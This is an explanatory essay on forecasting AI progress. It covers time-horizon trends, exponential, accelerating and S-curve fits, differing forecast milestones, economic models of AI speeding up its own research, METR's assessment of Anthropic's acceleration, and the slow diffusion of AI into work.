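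The horizon may also start from a lower level on real work. OpenAI's records of its own research implied a 50% horizon of about two hours in October 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, that lower start alone moves the date when it reaches a work-year from July 2028 to about February 2030. Naam would expect an even later date, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. However, those four months are too short a period to establish a growth rate.

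### Three curves through the same past

The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time, which makes growth exponential. But each doubling could take less time than the last, for example because AI increasingly speeds up AI research. Or growth could follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off near a ceiling.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and the total time for n doublings is:

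time = 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The 7.4 doublings to a work-year take about 22 months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time for n doublings never exceeds 40 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into that time, and the curve would reach an infinite horizon in June 2029. Because no real system can do this, the curve must stop describing AI before then, and the date is not a forecast.

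The next table compares this curve with steady doubling and with an S-curve that has an arbitrary ceiling of 400 hours. All three pass through 12 hours in February 2026.

| Curve | Horizon in February 2025 | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 1.5 hours | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 2.1 hours | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 400 hours | 1.5 hours | August 2027 | Never |

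The curves give similar values for February 2025 but very different dates for when the horizon reaches a work-year. METR estimated a horizon of 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that month, with an interval from 32 to 106 minutes. The curve with shortening doubling times is slightly above that interval, but all three curves fall within it if the true horizon in February 2026 was 9 hours instead of 12, which is well within the uncertainty for Opus 4.6.

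Moss found the same problem with METR's actual data. An exponential curve, two accelerating curves and an S-curve fitted the results about equally well. The exponential curve reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, while the accelerating curves reached it in November 2027 and January 2028. The exponential curve reached a 125-year horizon in July 2032, and the accelerating curves reached it in December 2029 and June 2030. The S-curve almost never reached either horizon. Moss's method differs from the worked example, so the gaps between these dates are more informative than the dates.

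Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date stayed almost exactly where Moss's prior had put it, so the data contained almost no information about it. *Think Fast* (2026) had similar trouble when measuring how well models do without writing out their reasoning. An exponential curve explained 87% of the variation in its results, a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date explained 82%, and a straight line explained 46%. Small changes in the data moved the date in the second curve a long way.

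### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most detailed argument that growth will level off. It fits an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. On its curve, growth stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered an S-curve, but put that turning point far in the future.

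The difference comes partly from how each group measured errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 4-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, influenced the fit far more. Their curve had smaller errors by that measure than METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it.

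Later results count strongly against this curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which this one places in mid-2025. Leading models then had horizons of roughly two to three hours, so the ceiling would be about four to six hours. The low end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in early 2026, is 8.5 hours. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling could still be right.

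Ge and colleagues also give a reason, independent of that curve, to expect a slowdown. They treat a model's ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason in steps. Each follows its own S-curve. Reasoning is still improving when the base model's progress slows, so the product can keep growing almost exponentially. Growth levels off only when both have matured and nothing replaces them. They estimate that the base model passed its turning point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026.

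On this account, the past exponential came from a series of breakthroughs, and extending it means assuming there will be more. That describes the history reasonably well, but it doesn't show that the series is about to end. The two-part model and METR's exponential gave similar projections until about July 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. This is only mild evidence against the predicted slowdown, because the two projections had just begun to diverge.

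### What could tell the curves apart

Researchers could distinguish the curves by measuring several doublings in a row on the same kind of tasks. Steady doubling times would support an exponential, shrinking ones faster-than-exponential growth, and lengthening ones an S-curve. This is difficult because the curves separate slowly and the error bars are wide.

In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says that its intervals have usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, and further for recent models. At that size, the intervals of two estimates overlap until one estimate is four times the other. In the worked example, the curve with shortening doublings takes about 22 months to reach four times the level of steady doubling, and by then it has already reached a work-year. Steady doubling takes about 27 months to reach four times the level of the S-curve. Clear evidence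 about which curve is right could therefore arrive too late for people to prepare.

This calculation treats each measurement separately. Comparing many models would help somewhat, and METR notes that relative comparisons between models are a little more precise. But the models attempt the same tasks, so adding models does not remove errors in those tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's results cannot separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a plainly better model released 15 months later.

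More long tasks with measured human times would narrow the intervals, since METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Longer tasks could also change the shape of the curve. The longest current task takes about 30 hours, and a work-year is nearly 70 times that. As Nguyen and Fithian warned, difficulty may not keep rising with length as it has so far, so horizons could jump or stall without a matching change in ability.

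Evidence about causes, such as a speedup in AI research or a shortage of computing power, may settle the question sooner than the horizons will.

### How the milestone changes the date

A forecaster also has to decide what level of ability counts. Moss uses a horizon of 125 years as one possible threshold for what the AI Futures Project calls an automated coder, an AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 14.3 doublings above 12 hours. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach this threshold in November 2030, more than two years after it reaches a horizon of one work-year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the date would be September 2028. Whether doubling times stay constant or shrink matters much more for this threshold than for a work-month, because it is so much further away.

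Surveys and forecasting websites use other milestones. Metaculus, a website where users forecast public questions, asks about both "weakly general" and "general" AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel about AGI. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about two more milestones. The table gives the median answer to each question.

| Question | What AI has to do | Median |
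|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI (July 2026) | Pass a fixed set of tests in language, mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI (July 2026) | Pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Expert panel, AGI (spring 2026) | Outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks (2023) | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
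| AI Impacts, all jobs (2023) | Make every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |

The medians are up to 88 years apart, but much of that gap comes from differences in what is being forecast rather than disagreement about AI progress. A single system can pass a fixed set of tests without being able to do any job well. Assembling a model car requires robotics, which may improve at a different rate from software. The panel's AGI has to outperform most professionals in every relevant occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay it.

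The 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts medians is harder to explain. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone used the machines. Different respondents answered each question, and those considering whole occupations may have thought of duties that those considering tasks overlooked. Such a large difference between answers to nearly equivalent questions is a strong reason not to treat either median as a precise estimate.

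Even a short definition can be ambiguous. In an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2040. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Automating a few very common occupations might satisfy the second reading but fall far short of the first.

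The published medians also exclude respondents who answered "never". At the 90% level, where the median was 2075, 28 of the 170 respondents gave that answer. Counting those answers as later than any date would move the median to the year by which about 60% of the other respondents' dates fall, so 2075 is too early for the group as a whole.

### Dates that depend on conditions

A conditional forecast applies only if something else is true. The expert panel's median date of 2050, for example, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050, so their unconditional median date would be later.

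Other forecasts assume nothing interrupts research. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to suppose science would continue "without major negative disruption", and AI Impacts used a similar condition. A war, a financial crash or a worldwide ban on large training runs would therefore not prove those forecasts wrong. Many current forecasts also assume that companies and governments do not deliberately slow AI down. That assumption matters more now that Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called for slower progress.

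To turn a conditional forecast into an overall probability, a forecaster has to weight each case by how likely it is. Suppose someone gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 without a deliberate slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Two people could agree on both conditional forecasts and still give different overall probabilities because they disagree about how politically likely a slowdown is.

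"If nobody slows AI down" can mean two things. A government deciding whether to act wants to know what would happen if it did nothing, while a bettor whose wager is cancelled after a slowdown wants to know what usually happens in cases where nobody acts. The answers can differ because governments are more likely to step in when progress is alarmingly fast. Cases of slow progress would then make up a larger share of those without a slowdown, so the bettor's date would be later than the one the government needs.

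Comparing medians is useful only if the questions and conditions match. In an Epoch AI podcast with Erdil, recorded about a year and a half after the *AI Timelines* dialogue, his then colleague Matthew Barnett expected AI capable of driving economic growth of 30% a year in 10 to 15 years, or perhaps sooner. But his median for the growth itself was 20 years or slightly more, because he was only 70% to 80% sure that such AI would produce it. If that probability is 75%, the chance of growth reaches 50% only when the chance of having the AI reaches 67%, even if growth follows immediately.

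Both men also estimated when the economy would first grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil said about 35 years, roughly three times Barnett's estimate of 10 to 15. Comparing Erdil's 30 years for AI that could do any remote job with Barnett's 20 years for 30% growth would make their views look much closer than they were, because those estimates are for different events.

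## Whether AI research will speed itself up

If each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last, the usual explanation is that AI is speeding up AI research. Companies use their models to do AI research, the research produces better models, and those models help with the next round. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of this loop in 1965, in which an intelligent machine repeatedly upgrades itself. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* recounts his idea while arguing that *AI 2027* probably won't come true.

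AI could also speed up its own development by helping to design and manufacture chips, but most of the argument concerns software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, defines software to include the algorithms that train a model, later improvements to the trained model, and better ways of using computing power when the model runs. A company can copy a better algorithm to its existing chips within days, whereas new chips take much longer to design and manufacture.

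In November 2026 METR reported that the test scores of Anthropic's models were rising faster than before. This acceleration has been measured, but the claim that AI caused most of it is an inference, and the claim that it will compound is a forecast.

### A model of the loop

Economists often describe innovation with a formula that can also be applied to AI research:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

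A is the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work a model does with a fixed amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how strongly extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 62% faster, because they duplicate some work and wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast once A has doubled.

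As long as people do all the research, a company has to keep hiring just to maintain its rate of progress. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, a research staff that doubles every year eventually doubles A about every 17 months.

If AI does all the research, better software also means more research labour from the same chips. The simplest assumption is that L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses a β of 1 and a first doubling time of one year.

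| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in doubling time, each doubling | 13% shorter | None | 23% longer |
| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 8 years |
| Total time for 11 doublings | 6 years | 11 years | 38 years |

Eleven doublings make the software 2,048 times as good. Full automation alone does not guarantee an explosion, since AI does all the research in every column. In the last column, AI researchers keep improving their successors, but discoveries become harder more quickly than the researchers improve.

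The difference between the two exponents determines the change in doubling time, so λ = 0.8 with β = 0.6 gives the same 13% as the λ of 1.2 used above. That higher value may look implausible, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. There is too little public data to determine either exponent, and small errors can reverse the result, because doubling times lengthen instead of shortening when λ is below β.

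In the λ = 1.2 case, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such runaway growth is harder to reach than recent models based on economics imply. One neglected quantity is the generation time, or how long one trip around the loop takes. In the formula above, every improvement helps with the next one immediately, but in practice a company first has to train a model, test it and put it to work.

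Suppose each trip takes three months however good the models are, and the first trip doubles A, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8, and so on. A would be 1,024 times its starting value after one year and about 69 billion times after two. With a minimum time per trip, A never becomes infinite, but it can still grow far faster than exponentially, and the resulting changes could be too fast for people to manage.

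There is a little evidence about how long each generation of models takes. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October 2026. That is a new model every month or two. Because a company can develop several models at once, it may take longer for one model to help build the next.

### What could slow the loop down

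AI does not yet supply all the research labour. If it speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the total:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original working time that AI can help with, and k is how many times faster AI makes that share. If AI did half the work instantly, the whole project would go only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast, the project would also go about twice as fast.

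Forethought considers the critical milestone for a software-driven intelligence explosion to be AI that can handle the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing new systems. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* acknowledges that current systems struggle with longer and less well-defined tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that they can already do much of AI research. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he observes that many researchers' tasks amount to a few hours of work for a person, while the best model at the time had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

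In OpenAI's records, its agents completed only about a third of the company's four- to eight-hour research tasks, which is a reason for caution. Even if AI could do every such task, someone would still have to divide a project into tasks and decide which were worth doing. That work may take up a small share of researchers' time but determine how fast the research goes.

The amount of code that companies write is an easy but imperfect measure of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality.

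Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, nevertheless argued that the eightfold rise in code output implies a large gain in research productivity. If coding had been half the job, and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before, engineers could at most have doubled their code output. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work limits output less strictly than this. Kwa (2026) tried several economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers.

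This calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before and that the code is no wordier. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. One reader commented on Kwa's post that they could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. When code becomes easier to produce, people write code they would previously have considered a waste of time. The eightfold rise is therefore good evidence that AI has changed programming at Anthropic, but only weak evidence of how much it has sped up research.

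Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. If progress depends equally on the two, and AI doubles the labour while computing power stays fixed, research output rises by only 41%. This halves the effective λ in the growth formula, for example from 1.2 to 0.6. Each doubling then takes 32% longer than the one before, instead of 13% less time.

People who believe in the software loop can reply that automated researchers would choose better experiments, and that more efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. Both replies are reasonable, but some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, so companies can't replace every large experiment with a small one. The outcome depends on how far better thinking can substitute for computing power, which the formula does not show.

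Extra researchers also have to work in parallel, which is difficult because one experiment often depends on the result of another. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many AI researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. The economist Phil Trammell developed this objection in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites. He concludes that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI automates research and development.

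*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* objects more generally that every feedback loop eventually meets a limit. Smartphone sales grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when the market became saturated. Evolution can improve its own mechanisms, such as mutation rates, yet this has not produced runaway growth in biology. Such cases are a good reason to expect any AI explosion to end, but they are a poor guide to how far it would go first, because smartphones had already spread across the world before their growth slowed.

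### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's assessment is the most detailed outside study of the loop at an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR was not paid, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

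Besides the interviews and internal test scores, METR examined records of the computing power used to train models, estimates of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. thezvi quotes METR's description of this access.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, said Anthropic made as much progress in a year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

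Press accounts give different ranges for the speed-up because METR published several, each covering a different kind of uncertainty. The table also includes two estimates from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's tests of new models. The system-card figures come from thezvi and Infobae, and the figures for other analysis choices and for all developers come from Bot Mutiny.

| Estimate | Speed-up | What it describes |
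|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | The company's estimate in September 2026 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | Index scores without the newest internal models |
| METR, main calculation | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Index scores including those models |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | The same question with different methods |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | The result when other companies' models are included |
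| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | Progress on well-specified tasks |

The 95% interval reflects the scatter in the scores under METR's preferred method. Changing the method gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, the lowest of which is almost no speed-up. thezvi calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but METR said only that values in that range would not surprise it, given everything it had seen. Some METR staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

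The estimated speedup can depend heavily on when the faster period is assumed to begin. Anthropic made a similar calculation in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It found that growth had sped up 1.86 times if the faster period began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6, about two months before Mythos. The later start left very few models in the faster period, so one strong result dominated the estimate. METR's estimate depends less on Mythos because its data included later models.

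The figure for all developers is lower, so a doubling at Anthropic does not establish a doubling across the industry. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Another possibility is that Anthropic has sped up more than other companies, which is consistent with OpenAI's report of only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

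Anthropic had given the public a more cautious account. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's August 2026 risk report acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

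METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

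In an earlier review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which METR's later estimate suggests has happened.

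### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but called that figure substantially uncertain. It based the guess partly on ruling out faster growth in training compute, which it was confident had not happened. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but could not rule out other causes, such as a few unusually good research ideas.

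METR thought that other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew later. If so, the date when the index began to rise faster is a poor guide to when AI began to make a large difference.

The staff polls give much larger numbers than the index. Anthropic staff reported a 12-fold gain in productivity from the most capable internal model, about twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster individual does not make a whole company faster by the same amount.

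A wider METR survey (2026) suggests another reason for the gap. The median respondent said that AI tools had made them three times as fast, but had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value when people spend the time they save on less important work. Respondents also estimated that in March 2025 AI was making their work 1.3 times as valuable. In METR's experiment with software developers from about that time, AI tools made people slower. This is a reason to doubt that people can judge such effects in their own work, though the two results don't directly contradict each other because the groups were different.

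Suppose the 80% is right and refers to the extra speed. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 80% of the increase and other causes for 20%. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2). So even if Anthropic's overall pace has doubled, AI alone may not have doubled it. This matters because the company's commitment to stronger precautions concerns a speed-up caused by AI. However, both METR figures are uncertain enough that the speed-up from AI could be above or below two.

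Most of AI's contribution still comes from helping researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers described "signs of life", or early results suggesting that such contributions might come soon. Someone can therefore accept METR's estimate and still say that recursive self-improvement has not begun, if they define it as AI developing its successor without people.

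Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic removed key measures from the public report, including METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. McCandlish explained, according to ETV Bharat, that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they would also apply if the removed evidence were weaker than METR believed.

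METR disclosed some limits on its own independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could later lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which left METR unable to verify the division. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that subject, so the change doesn't suggest that Anthropic was hiding an unwelcome result.

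### Whether the speed-up will compound

A feedback loop can speed up progress without making it keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses the difference using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop shows how strongly an improvement feeds back on itself.

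Suppose that making models 10% better raises research output by 5%, and that this extra research makes models another 4% better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. The original 10% improvement leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%. Each round adds less than the last because the product is below 1. If the product were 1, each round would add as much as the last, and if it were above 1, each would add more.

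In the growth formula, the long-run product is λ/β if AI supplies all the research labour. Suppose λ/β is 1.2, but people still do so much of the work that a 10% improvement in AI raises total research labour by only 3%. The product is then 1.2 × 0.3, or 0.36. The loop sustains itself only if the product is at least 1, so a 10% improvement in AI would have to raise research labour by at least 8.3%. The last stages of automation could therefore matter much more than the early ones.

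In September 2026, before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues published a rough calculation suggesting that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves but are getting stronger. The two results are compatible, because a loop with a product below 1 can still make progress much faster. Cunningham works at METR, so the calculation does not come from a sceptical outsider.

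They also distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities, because AI might become much better at improving scores on AI research benchmarks without becoming equally useful at other valuable work. Anthropic's index covers tasks that computers can check easily, which excludes work like choosing a research direction. If the index is rising mainly because of narrow gains, faster growth in the index will speed up the next round of research less than it would if the gains were broad.

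Naam, who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion, sees a gap between benchmarks and real research. If that gap persists, measured capability could keep accelerating while AI's contribution to research grows more slowly. But OpenAI's agents have improved on real research tasks too, so the gap does not show that the contribution has stopped growing. Naam's argument is stronger against using benchmark trends to predict when research will be automated than against the idea that AI can speed up its own development.

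METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress during the next 12 months. It found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments, and concluded there was a significant risk of further acceleration. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information.

The absence of a visible bottleneck is also weaker evidence for a software-only explosion than it appears. METR found that training compute had not begun to grow faster, but it did not find that computing power had stopped growing. Anthropic's recent progress therefore can't show how quickly AI would improve if the supply of chips stayed roughly fixed, which is the case Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about. The evidence for the software loop would be stronger if progress kept accelerating while computing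 power for both training and experiments grew more slowly.

Some forecasters extrapolate measures of automation instead of capability scores. In a post that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd does this with Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. Lifland and colleagues drew on the same data for their late-2027 date, so the two forecasts do not independently support each other.

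The share of tasks done by AI can also mislead as a guide to the speed of research. Companies probably hand over the tasks that AI does best first, so the remaining ones may be harder to automate. Each further step also adds more speed when less work is left. If AI does 80% of the original work instantly, research can go 5 times as fast, and at 90% it can go 10 times as fast. Automating the last few per cent could therefore bring an enormous speed-up, which may not happen if people still have to do that work.

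The measured speed-up compares progress before and after October 2025, so it cannot show whether progress has settled at the new rate or will accelerate again. If equal gains on the index represent roughly equal percentage gains in A, the growth formula makes the testable prediction that a one-time increase in research labour will raise the rate of progress only until harder discoveries bring it back down. For Anthropic to keep improving its models at twice the old rate, its effective research labour, or a substitute for it, would have to grow faster than before.

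A return to the old rate of progress in 2027 would therefore suggest that AI had given Anthropic a temporary boost. A steady rate of about twice the old one would suggest that AI's help was still growing, provided that other inputs had not sped up. Progress would be compounding only if the rate itself kept rising across several generations of models, on broad research tasks as well as on benchmarks. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would within weeks publish its own analysis of its rate of progress, but a single company report could add only a little to the year of data METR had already examined.

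## How quickly new abilities change work and the economy

Even if Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the old rate, its customers may not change how they work any faster. Two people can therefore agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still expect different economies. One may expect most firms to have rebuilt their operations around AI by then, while the other expects most to be using it for a few extra tasks.

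Cotra thinks this difference explains much of the remaining dispute about AI. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the world. She illustrates the difference by supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year.

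On the fast view, AI improves itself through software alone, becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. On what Cotra calls the slow view, the feedback loop also needs automated factories and chip production, so the same transformation takes years. Many sceptics expect neither and think AI might only speed up research modestly, or keep it going at its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated.

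Cotra says some people expect AGI to sustain economic growth of 2% a year, or to add half a percentage point to it. An economy growing at 2% a year is 22% larger after ten years, and one growing at 2.5% is 28% larger. At 30% a year, the rate Barnett discussed with Erdil, it would be nearly 14 times as large.

Forecasters disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a mild version, which makes the wait between AGI and radical change look longer. Someone who calls a 2027 system AGI and expects ordinary growth in 2037 may disagree very little with someone who expects strong AGI in 2040.

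### Four stages from invention to effect

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people use it, and that a long chain of events separates a new ability from its effects. They divide the chain into four stages. The table follows Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
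| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials comparing people with and without the product | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

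Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change work and the economy slowly even if its abilities keep improving rapidly, so they were puzzled when more people came to agree with them after the disappointing release of GPT-5. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model would not be evidence against their view.

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and redesign the building around them. In the United States, this change took about four decades after the first power stations opened in the early 1880s, even though the motors had worked from the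 start.

The economist Paul Krugman calls electrification a good precedent, because it helped economists understand why information technology paid off late. He gives equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without any radical new technology, and to the boom from information technology, which ended disappointingly early. A forecaster who considers only electrification therefore assumes that the payoff will be large as well as late.

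AI also spreads through existing computers and networks, so users don't have to wait for wiring or new buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this probably makes diffusion slightly faster, but they argue that it mostly makes adoption feel faster, since people have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it.

### Reliability and safety

A model can have a skill but not be reliable enough at it to sell. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but practicing law involves different tasks from answering exam questions. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discussed why AI agents succeed in some settings and fail in others. Narayanan pointed to how much harm errors do, and said he found agents that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because a wrong purchase wastes money while a bad paragraph does the reader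 little harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that where mistakes can take away someone's life or freedom, organisations adopt AI decades after its invention. They compiled about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit a crime, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the technologist Steve Newman quotes their example of a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

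Such failures also slow invention, because developers need feedback from real use to improve a product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each improvement depended on road tests, which developers could expand only as far as safety allowed.

### How one slow step limits the whole

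Slow steps limit other work just as they limit AI research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project now takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster.

The 20 hours of unchanged work used to take up 20% of the project and now take up 71%, so the firm has a stronger reason to shorten them. Halving them would once have cut the project's total time by 10%, but would now cut it by 36%, from 28 hours to 18. An optimist can therefore expect firms to try to reduce each bottleneck as it appears.

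Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a strong incentive is often not enough. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They also find that many of the easy gains have come from earlier technologies, and that the remaining bottlenecks are often regulatory. In law, both sides in a dispute may use AI to produce more documents, which makes more work for each side without improving the outcome.

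Employment in radiology is hard to predict from AI's abilities alone. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show projections that the profession will grow for decades, although nobody has identified an ability that explains why radiologists are still needed. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

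### The reply from the authors of "AI 2027"

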